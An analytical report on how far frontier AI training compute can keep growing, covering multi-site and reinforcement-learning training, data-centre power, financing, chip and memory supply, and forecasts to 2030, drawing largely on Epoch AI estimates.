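Reinforcement learning can use distant sites without DiLoCo, because each attempt at a task is independent of the others and the trainer only has to send out the model's parameters.

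The chips that generate attempts can use slightly outdated parameters. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they often work with a version of the model that is two to five updates old, according to Epoch AI, and receive the next version while they work. Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines. Generating attempts took about four times as much compute as training on them.

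Even ordinary personal computers can generate the attempts that a model learns from. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated attempts for an 8.3-billion-parameter model, while a single Nvidia B200 on another continent trained it. The model's accuracy on questions about biomedical papers rose from 29 to 63 per cent.

Sending out the parameters is harder for frontier models. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance sends several terabytes of parameters to as many as thousands of GPUs after every update, typically every few minutes to tens of minutes. A GPU can't generate text with a half-updated model, so ByteDance's GPUs wait until the transfer is complete.

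TensorHub reduces this wait by keeping track of which GPUs already hold each version of the model. A GPU that needs a new version can copy it from any other GPU that has it, preferably a nearby one. This saves the most time between data centres, because the parameters don't have to cross the slow link separately for every group of GPUs. A terabyte takes 80 seconds to cross a link of 100 gigabits per second, so sending separate copies to 20 groups would take 27 minutes.

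In a test across data centres, TensorHub cut the time that the generating GPUs spent waiting by a factor of up to 19. This best-case figure comes from Ye and colleagues, who include the ByteDance engineers who built the system. It covers only waiting time, so it does not mean that training became 19 times faster. ByteDance already uses TensorHub in production.

A developer can move most of the work to other sites. Generating attempts can take more than 90 per cent of training time, according to Ye and colleagues, and the INTELLECT-2 figure implies about 80 per cent. If all sites used similar chips, a one-gigawatt training site could then keep four to nine gigawatts of generating chips busy elsewhere.

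Those other sites could also use weaker chips, because the replacement ratio is much lower for generating text than for training. A developer with a limited supply of the best chips could therefore reserve them for the trainer. If the trainer needed more than one site, its chips would still have to combine gradients over fast links or use a method such as DiLoCo.

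## Limits outside the run: power, money and chip supply

A developer that can coordinate chips over long distances still has to obtain them, pay for them and power them. Adding sites helps with limits that apply to one place, such as how much electricity the local grid can deliver, but not with limits on the total power, money or chips available. For example, splitting a 10-gigawatt run across 23 campuses doesn't reduce the total power it needs.

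### How large one site can get

The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (called xAI before SpaceX bought it). At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI put the site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of IT power. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the whole site could complete a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the size of Grok 4's training run, though SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor.

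Workers began clearing land for the site, next to an existing building, in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had about 278,000 H100-equivalents by that October, 556,000 by April 2026 and 1.1 million by June.

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing power at one site had grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Extending that trend to the end of November gives about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Colossus 2 has. The match is partly luck, because the trend is based on only a few sites. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors in its estimates, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

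Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Then it expected two sites to bring the record back to the trend: QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028. But the trend reaches about 5.3 million by January 2028, so Hyperion would be about 30 per cent below it.

The shortfall is larger for power. The power of the largest single site has been growing by 2.3× a year, and at that rate it would pass 4 gigawatts in the spring of 2028. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts around then. Larger sites could still appear, since the ranking includes only projects already under construction and companies have built working data centres on empty land in less than two years. But on current plans, the largest site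 will fall behind the trend in about a year.

(A "site" here can be several buildings. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that they should be less than 10 kilometres apart, which would include clusters like the ones Meta already trains across.)

### Why utilities hesitate over very large sites

Colossus 2 could not get enough power from the grid in time, so SpaceXAI put gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits. By July 2026 there were 69 turbines, totalling about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

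Other developers have the same problem. John Ketchum, who runs the large US utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some places could readily supply 1 gigawatt but that 5 would "take some work". Epoch AI gives several reasons:

- A utility has to invest in new power lines and other equipment before a large customer can connect. If demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt, the utility has to find someone else to pay for them. This is easier with several moderate loads in different regions than with one enormous load.
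- Connection requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. In that time, a record that doubles every seven months would double almost eight times.
- A very large load can make the grid unstable if it changes suddenly. Training draws fairly steady power, but the research and user traffic that later occupy the same chips do not.
- Even the highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. China, India and the European Union have some direct-current lines that carry more than 10.

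Companies can avoid the queue by generating their own power. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation, but within a year Colossus 2 had exceeded that. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres, although many may never run.

Off-grid power is usually a stopgap. *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's announcement on 29 November that the site was connecting to the regional grid for almost a gigawatt of additional power. The site probably needs the extra power. Epoch AI's default assumption for a company like this is that cooling and other overheads add 40 per cent. On that assumption, the current chips need about 1,740 megawatts in total, nearly everything the turbines could supply in July.

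### Spare capacity at smaller sites

Utilities build the grid to meet demand in the few peak hours of the year, so part of it is idle most of the time. In an extreme case, the Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland has about 800 megawatts of spare capacity and produces only 2 per cent of what it could in a year, because it runs only when local demand peaks. A nearby data centre could use that capacity the rest of the time.

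According to Epoch AI, Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the existing US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if those centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. The cuts would let the grid meet peak demand from everyone else.

A data centre on its own would lose only 0.9 per cent of a 100-day run, even if it shut down completely for those hours and all 22 fell within the run.

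How much capacity a run over many sites loses to planned shutdowns depends on the software. If 23 sites are in regions where electricity demand peaks at different times, there could be as many as 506 hours, or 21 per cent of the run, when one site is down and, in ordinary synchronous training, all the others have to wait. If the software instead gives the missing site's share of the batch to the others, the loss falls back to 0.9 per cent of the run's total capacity. The techniques that Meta uses to isolate failed copies of a model would therefore also help a developer use spare power. Planned shutdowns are easier to handle than failures because the developer knows about them in advance.

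The 76 gigawatts are also scattered across the country, and developers would compete for them with each other and with other electricity users. Epoch AI doubts that the power plants in its 10-gigawatt design could supply the data centres with as much power as the design assumes, but treats them as a sign that companies could find that much somewhere in the region.

### Local opposition

In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71 per cent of US adults opposed building an AI data centre in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54 per cent said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 per cent in January. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* collects both figures.

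Southaven residents complain of a constant drone from the turbines, which Gaffney compares to a plane that takes off and never leaves. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, calling the turbines a power plant without a permit. The US Department of Justice then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. Few data centres will have the federal government's support in court.

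Smaller sites can also face legal and regulatory obstacles. A Native American nation and the Sierra Club are fighting a 500-megawatt project near Buffalo, New York, in court, and the state has not decided whether the governor's July order on very large data centres covers it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*. The project's capacity is in the middle of the range Epoch AI proposes for its 23 sites.

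A developer with many sites has more of these fights, but each matters less. Suppose, for illustration, that every project had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. A developer with one campus would have a 10 per cent chance of losing all its planned capacity. A developer with 23 sites would have only a 9 per cent chance of completing them all, but on average it would lose just two or three, and it could build a few more than it needs. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because a national change in opinion or a new federal law would affect every site at once.

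Most companies would still choose a single campus if they could get the power, because many sites are harder to build and run than one. The data centre company Crusoe says it designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming to allow expansion to 10 gigawatts.

Besides expanding Colossus 2, SpaceX aims to build about 13 gigawatts of capacity across many sites by the end of 2027. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, think this is possible and say they have identified more than 9 gigawatts of it. As of early November, only 3.6 gigawatts were under construction. Even 9 gigawatts across many sites would be far more power than any utility has offered at a single site.

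### Total power

The power that a run needs follows from the formula for training compute:

power = training compute / (training time × useful operations per joule)

Spreading a training run across more data centres can't reduce the power the run needs. It can also lower utilisation, and therefore the useful operations per joule.

If chips stop getting more efficient and runs stay the same length, power has to rise one for one with compute. At 4.2× a year, a run that draws 1 gigawatt today becomes one that draws 310 gigawatts in four years:

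1 GW × 4.2⁴ ≈ 310 GW

That much power would be more than enough for every US home, based on the Better Data Center Project's figure that 177 gigawatts would power 65 per cent of them. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling.

The table shows how much two other factors could help. Performance per watt could improve by 1.4× a year, about the rate the largest sites have achieved since 2024. Runs could also lengthen from 100 days to about nine months, beyond which they are probably not worthwhile.

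| | Runs stay at 100 days | Runs lengthen to nine months |
|---|---|---|
| No gain in performance per watt | 310 GW | 114 GW |
| Gain of 1.4× a year | 81 GW | 30 GW |

Better chips cut the power requirement almost fourfold over four years and keep reducing it after that. Longer runs reduce it by a factor of 2.7, but only once. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency identified 93 large "AI factories" worldwide, with roughly 50 gigawatts planned in total. Even the most favourable figure for a single run, 30 gigawatts, is more than half of that.

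Spare grid capacity is also a one-off gain. Even if a single run could use all 76 gigawatts, a developer starting from 1 gigawatt would exhaust that capacity in three years without better chips and in slightly less than four years with them.

Weaker chips bring each of these limits only a little closer. At 16 bits, Huawei's CloudMatrix needs about 2.5 times as much power per FLOP/s as Nvidia's rack. On a path that grows by 4.2× a year, a developer with such chips would reach any given power limit about eight months before a developer with Nvidia chips.

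### How fast performance per watt improves

The performance per watt of leading supercomputers improved by 1.34× a year from 2019 to 2025. The differences between today's largest sites are mostly small, because many use chips of the same generation. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of computing power divided by its estimates of IT power. It also includes a site that OpenAI is due to use from late 2028.

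| Site | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 789 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1,139 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,184 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 1,209 |
| Abilene (Oracle) | 1,237 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle), planned | 2,917 |

New Carlisle is lower because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips. The last row combines 1,750 megawatts with the 5.1 million H100-equivalents projected in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Together they imply 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2 has now, or a gain of almost 1.6× a year.

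Much of that gain may come from the number format. H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations. Nvidia's earlier chips did twice as many of these per second as 16-bit ones, but its new Rubin GPU does 4.4 times as many. If the projection assumes Rubin, the gain for a developer that trains with 16-bit numbers would be

2.5 × 2 / 4.4 ≈ 1.1

This would be almost no improvement in two years. A developer that can train well with 8-bit numbers would get the full 2.5. So even if chip progress continues, the "no gain" row in the power table could be roughly right for a developer that buys the newest chips but can't use their shortest number formats.

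### Money

If chips stop improving, ten times the compute costs ten times as much. The number of sites makes little difference to the cost, because long-distance networks add only a few per cent.

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre and its chips at about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 310-gigawatt cluster would cost almost $12 trillion, about three times the $4 trillion that Morales's article gives for all data-centre spending up to 2030. With performance per watt improving by 1.4× a year, the cost would fall to about $3.1 trillion.

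This assumes that the price of a gigawatt of chips stays the same, so that the whole efficiency gain also lowers the cost. In the past, performance per dollar has improved a bit more slowly than that. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year while their hardware cost doubled each year, so performance per dollar grew about 1.25× a year. At that rate, the cluster would cost $4.8 trillion.

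A run does not have to cover the whole cost of its cluster, because the chips do other work before and after it. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. If a developer rented at that price, 100 days would cost:

| Cluster | Rent for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 1 GW | About $3 billion |
| 81 GW | $220–270 billion |
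| 310 GW | $850 billion to $1 trillion |

Several companies can afford a 1-gigawatt run today. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing by 4× a year and OpenAI's by 3×. These figures cover all of the companies' computing, not only training runs.

Spending growth of 4× a year is about enough to sustain the trend in training compute without better chips, but it can't last long. At that rate, Anthropic's spending would rise from about $40 billion a year now to $640 billion a year by late 2028. That is more than all US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking in early 2026, which was roughly $430 billion a year, or 1.4 per cent of GDP.

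The companies that build most of the data centres are reaching the limit of what they can pay for out of their own income. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep growing at the same rate. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June, enough for about two copies of Colossus 2, whose cost Epoch AI put at $35.8 billion that month.

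Epoch AI nevertheless argued in August, in a case study of Anthropic, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. The figures above make that plausible. A megawatt of capacity costs $38 million and brings in $10 million to $12 million a year, so its revenue matches its purchase price in three to four years, before electricity and other running costs. Lenders can accept that as long as customers keep paying. They would be much less willing to lend if revenue per megawatt fell, and developers trying to quadruple their compute every year would be affected first.

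An end to chip progress would make financing easier in one respect, because a data centre could earn its full rent for longer. Owners now have to recover their money before better chips make the old ones uncompetitive. Doubling the chips' useful life would roughly halve their capital cost per year, but that saving would sustain a trend of 4.2× a year for only about six months.

### The world supply of chips

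*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024. It grew by roughly 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chip, which had not yet contributed to the sales figures.

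Other figures for the same supply differ because they measure something else. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives growth of 3.3× a year in the total stock of computing power since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI gives capacity growth of 2.6× for the most recent year.

All of these rates include improvements in the chips. If each chip gets 1.41× faster every year, as in Epoch AI's decomposition of training runs, then the number of chips sold is growing by only about 1.8× a year:

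2.5 / 1.41 ≈ 1.8

If chips stopped improving and factories kept expanding at the same pace, the world's new computing power would grow 1.8× a year instead of 2.5×. To stay on the 4.2× trend, the number of chips in a frontier run would have to grow at least 2.7× a year, or 4.2× if runs also stopped getting longer. Developers could make up the difference for a while by giving one run a larger share of the chips, but spreading the run across more sites would not increase the supply.

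The 310-gigawatt run would need about 370 million H100-equivalents if it used chips like those in Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million in total by the end of 2025.

### Packaging, memory and wafers

Making an AI chip requires three main inputs, and a shortage of any one holds up production. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Factories make many of these dies on each wafer. The second is high-bandwidth memory. The third is advanced packaging, which mounts the logic and memory side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. Nvidia uses TSMC's version, called CoWoS.

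Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic goes into phones and other computers, whereas CoWoS and high-bandwidth memory have few uses outside AI chips.

Packaging ran short first. TSMC has nearly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity in each of the past three years, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Cortex Advisory cites a projection that the gap between supply and demand will narrow from about 20 per cent at the start of 2026 to 10 per cent at the end.

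The main shortage is now in memory. In the second half of 2025 the four US designers increased production of chips that need a lot of memory, such as Nvidia's B300 and Google's seventh-generation TPU, and used nearly all of the memory supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. All three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three, and for the machines to equip those lines.

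Component costs have shifted in the same way. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52 per cent of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

A memory shortage is a particular problem for a developer that wants to use more chips instead of better ones, because each extra chip needs its own memory and packaging, while a faster logic die can do more arithmetic with the same amount of memory. If chip design stays the same, demand for logic dies, memory and packaging has to grow as fast as compute. Packaging capacity that doubles every year would then support compute growth of 2× a year, less than half the 4.2× trend.

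Wafers have been less of a problem because AI companies can buy those that would otherwise go into other products. AI companies use 12 per cent of the supply, so they could in principle expand about eightfold by outbidding everyone else. If chips stopped improving and the wafer supply stayed at its 2025 level, this room for expansion would last 2.3 years at 2.5× annual growth, or a year and a half at 4.2×. The supply is actually growing, but phone makers would not give up all their wafers at any price AI companies are likely to offer.

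The final limit may be the machines that print the finest patterns on wafers with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes that draws on an interview with SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel, gives the following figures:

700 machines in 2030 / 3.5 machines per gigawatt of AI chips = 200 GW

This is presumably a yearly rate, since a machine keeps printing wafers for as long as it runs. If so, the 310-gigawatt run would need the output of every such machine in the world for more than a year and a half, leaving none for phones, laptops or anyone else's AI. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and expects to reach only about 100 by 2030, so money alone would not raise the limit quickly.

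Adding data centres doesn't ease the limits on power, money or chip supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that almost all AI chips come from one company in Taiwan. A new site competes with existing sites for those chips, so if it gets them sooner, another site gets them later. A network between sites can let one training run use chips that a company already owns in several places. A developer with three half-used clusters could then train a larger model without buying more chips, though this would be a one-time gain.

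## What this means for forecasts of training compute

Forecasters usually project training compute by extending past growth rates. They need a starting point, a growth rate for each factor and a view on which rates can last.

### From Grok 4 to 2030

The largest known training run is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, although these figures rest mainly on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

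That many H100-hours is equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for 102 days. The table starts from a run with that chip count and length, though the real one may have used more chips for less time, and extends it by five years at the growth rates since 2018. Each year, chip speed grows 1.41×, run length 1.53× and chip count 1.93×. In this baseline, utilisation stays constant and total training compute keeps growing 4.17× a year.

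| What stops growing | Growth in compute per year | Compute in mid-2030 if chip count keeps its trend | Chips needed to stay on the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.17× | 6.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.7 million |
| Chip speed | 2.96× | 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 15 million |
| Run length | 2.73× | 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 23 million |
| Both | 1.93× | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 126 million |

Even in the bottom row, the 2030 run is 27 times the size of Grok 4's, because it uses 2.7 million chips instead of 100,000. If chip count instead grew by the 1.69× a year that Epoch AI measured directly, every figure in the third column would be about half as large. If compute kept growing 5× a year, as it has for recent language models, the top row would be 1.6 × 10³⁰.

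Training compute would keep growing even if chips stopped improving, and its growth would slow by a smaller proportion than chip progress, because chip speed is only one of three growing factors. With no chip progress and the other two factors on trend, compute would reach the top row's 6.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP 19 months late. If chip progress halved, the delay would be about eight months.

The losses from horizontal scaling can also be expressed as delays. If training compute grows 4.17× a year, a 5 per cent slowdown from splitting a run between sites delays the forecast by less than two weeks, and a 30 per cent slowdown delays it by three months. A developer that needs 9.2 weaker chips to replace each better one, and can't get any extra, is about a year and a half behind. These losses are one-off, whereas a lower growth rate reduces compute much more in the long run because its effect compounds.

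The scenarios all begin in mid-2025, and chips have improved since then. A halt that began now would cut compute in mid-2030 by a factor of about 3.4 instead of 5.6.

The top row has a more serious problem, because run length growing by 1.53× a year would extend the 102-day run to 857 days. No developer is likely to train a single model for more than two years.

### Why runs stop getting longer

A longer run has to start earlier if the model is to come out on the same date. It then uses older training methods, and chips bought when the same money bought less computing power. At some point the developer would get a better model by waiting and training for a shorter time with better methods and chips. In its simplest form, the trade-off is

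useful training = L × e^(−gL)

where L is the length of the run in years and g is the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware, on a logarithmic scale. The result is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by 3× a year and that hardware delivers 1.35× as much performance per dollar each year, so:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40

1 / 1.40 ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI also estimates that the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms, which might be improving by anything from 2× to 6× a year. Faster progress in algorithms would make the best run shorter. If chips stopped improving, there would be less reason to wait for better ones, and the best length would rise to about 11 months. The longer run would partly offset the stall, but it would add only about a quarter to training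 compute, and only once.

The limit is soft. By the same formula, a run half as long as the best one achieves 82 per cent as much, and extending a run from 102 days to 8.6 months makes it 2.5 times as long but only 1.4 times as useful. A developer in a hurry to release could reasonably stop well short of nine months.

Epoch AI calculates that if run length keeps growing by 1.4× a year, it will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 per cent range from August 2025 to September 2029. A preview of an earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, allowed runs of up to a year and put the date at around 2029. It also estimated that, with run length fixed, training compute would grow by 3.2× a year instead of 4.8×.

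In the most realistic scenarios, training runs lengthen for another year or two and then stay at that length. If chips keep improving and runs are capped at 8.6 months, forecast training compute in 2030 is about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If chips stall and runs are capped at 11 months, it is about 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI says a developer can make up for the lost growth by building larger clusters faster or by spreading a run over more of them. To replace run length that was growing by 1.4× a year, it has to add 1.4× more chips every year on top of its usual growth. Joining existing sites can supply some of these chips. A developer that joined three equal sites would replace a little over three years of growth in run length, if it could take all three away from their other work.

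Single sites should be enough for on-trend training runs for a while. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, or 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.6 months. An on-trend run at that date would need 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so Fairwater could complete it in about four months if it did nothing else. A run of 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would occupy almost five such sites for the full 8.6 months. It would need a long-distance network unless somebody had built a site five times as large by then.

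### Do longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in AI companies' computing power was likely to slow soon, for a reason that has little to do with physical limits. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows what a much larger cluster will earn, and a mistake on that scale could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. Investors will therefore expand in steps of perhaps ten times, and wait to see what the models from one step earn before they pay for the next.
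3. The larger the step, the longer the time from planning a project to releasing the model. Each extra factor of ten adds about a year.
4. So the steps come further and further apart, and growth slows.

The third premise rests on the following estimates.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
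| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the total was growing by about 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess is that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

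Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

The argument's second premise looks weakest. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 factors of ten, so adding a year for each would delay the result by less than two years. The delay grows to five years because the waits accumulate, which happens only if each step waits for the last. If companies start the next data centre while the current one is still under construction, a longer lead time makes them order earlier without slowing their growth. OpenAI seems to be doing that. It has signed deals that could commit it to spending more than $1 trillion, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI also accepts that investors might learn to judge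 a model's economic value before its release, for example from better benchmarks.

The third premise has not held up well for data centres. SpaceXAI went from clearing land at Colossus 2 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents in about 16 months, while the table gives two to three years for a site in that price range. When Epoch AI wrote the argument, it expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than it expects now. Epoch AI did allow for this kind of error, saying that lead times might rise by only four months for each factor of ten. Chip factories are harder to build quickly because their machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

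Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute by Anthropic and OpenAI has also grown faster than the 2.2× baseline so far. This means the slowdown had not begun by late 2026, but it does not refute the argument, which is about what happens at ten or a hundred times the 2025 scale.

Building several sites at once helps with some rows of the table. By Epoch AI's figures, ten data centres at $3 billion each could be ready a year sooner than one at $30 billion, and investors could stop after the fourth if returns were disappointing. More sites can't shorten the wait for a chip factory. The scenario in which chips and run length both stall requires 126 million H100-class chips, and Epoch AI estimates that new factories would be needed somewhere in the tens or hundreds of millions.

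The argument also concerns a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two, because a company can give them a larger share of that compute.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A developer can also increase its compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The range reflects uncertainty about the delay between a chip's sale and its use. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were.

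The share changes according to

share after t years = starting share × (developer's growth / supply growth)ᵗ

OpenAI's computing power grew by about 4× a year in both 2024 and 2025. The supply of new computing power has been growing by about 2.5× a year, or 1.8× without the improvement in chips. In each range below, the shorter time is for a developer that starts with a 15 per cent share, and the longer time is for one that starts with 10 per cent.

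| Developer's growth per year | Supply growth per year | Years until it uses half of world compute | Years until it uses all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.5× | 6.6–8.8 | 10–13 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 2.6–3.4 | 4.0–4.9 |
| 3× | 1.8× | 2.4–3.2 | 3.7–4.5 |
| 4× | 1.8× | 1.5–2.0 | 2.4–2.9 |

At 4× growth a year, a developer in OpenAI's position would need half of the world's AI chips by about 2028 or 2029. At 3×, it would not need that share until well into the 2030s. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its electrical power would grow by about 2.5× a year and its computing power by perhaps 3.5×, which is between the two rates.

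If chips stopped improving, the world's supply of compute would grow more slowly, and a developer whose compute grows 4× a year would reach half of the world total within two years.

Each company has even less room to grow faster than the chip supply because several are competing for the same chips. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20 per cent of the supply between them, grow 4× a year while supply grows 3×, and use about 80 per cent within five years. If supply grew 2.5× a year, they would reach that share in three years. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest AI developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38 per cent of 16 million. If all five grew 4× a year from then on, they would run out of chips at the start of 2028.

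A forecast that treats chip count as unlimited leaves out how large a share of the world's chips a training run would need. The last column of the scenario table gives the number of chips that a developer would need, not necessarily the number it would buy. If the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grew by 1.8× a year, there would be about 280 million by mid-2030, and the scenario in which both factors stall would put 45 per cent of them on one training run. By comparison, OpenAI had a 10 to 15 per cent share for its whole business, including serving a billion users.

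A developer could also devote a larger share of its existing chips to its largest training run. Raising that share from 10 to 40 per cent of its compute would quadruple the run's compute, equivalent to one more year of growth at the usual rate. But those chips are needed for other work. In Transformer's article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2025 would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and called that "pretty irresponsible".

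Multi-site training matters more because of how developers gain their share of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and they add to it by renting from more providers. Anthropic's largest campus held about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or some 40 per cent of its estimated total. The rest was elsewhere and consisted of three families of chips (Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's). A network can join distant sites, but a single training run across such different chips is harder to arrange. Much of the compute that Anthropic has gained may therefore be more usable for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers than for one very large pretraining run.

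Once a frontier developer can no longer increase the share of the chip supply it uses for training, its training compute can grow only as fast as that supply. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4× annual growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, because even constant spending keeps adding chips.

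### How earlier forecasts have done

The simplest forecast is that training compute grows by 4 to 5× a year. Epoch AI recommended this in May 2024, after checking that the same rule, applied to GPT-3 from 2020, would have predicted the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra fairly well. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the rule predicts between 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025, when Grok 4 was released. Grok 4's training compute is estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within that range.

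The rule was less obvious beforehand. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have projected that training compute would grow by anywhere from 3× to 7× a year. Over five years, the low and high projections differ by a factor of almost 70.

Later in 2024 Epoch AI asked whether growth of 4× a year could continue to 2030, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. It expected power to be the first limit. The calculation started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts, and scaled it up 5,000 times. It then allowed for chips four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and runs three times as long:

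27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single campus could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts, and a network of sites 2 to 45 gigawatts. Its central projection therefore relied on multi-site training. Epoch assumed links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centres, and argued that bandwidth would be much easier to obtain than power. Meta has since described links near or above the top of that range, so the bandwidth assumption looks sound.

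The same formula can be run without the improvement in chips. The power needed rises to about 22 gigawatts, far beyond any single campus in the forecast but still within the range for a network. If runs don't get longer either, it rises to 68 gigawatts, and even the network is too small. Horizontal scaling could therefore have rescued the projection from a complete halt in chip efficiency, but not from that and fixed run lengths together. (Part of the efficiency gain has already arrived, so the real exposure is now smaller.)

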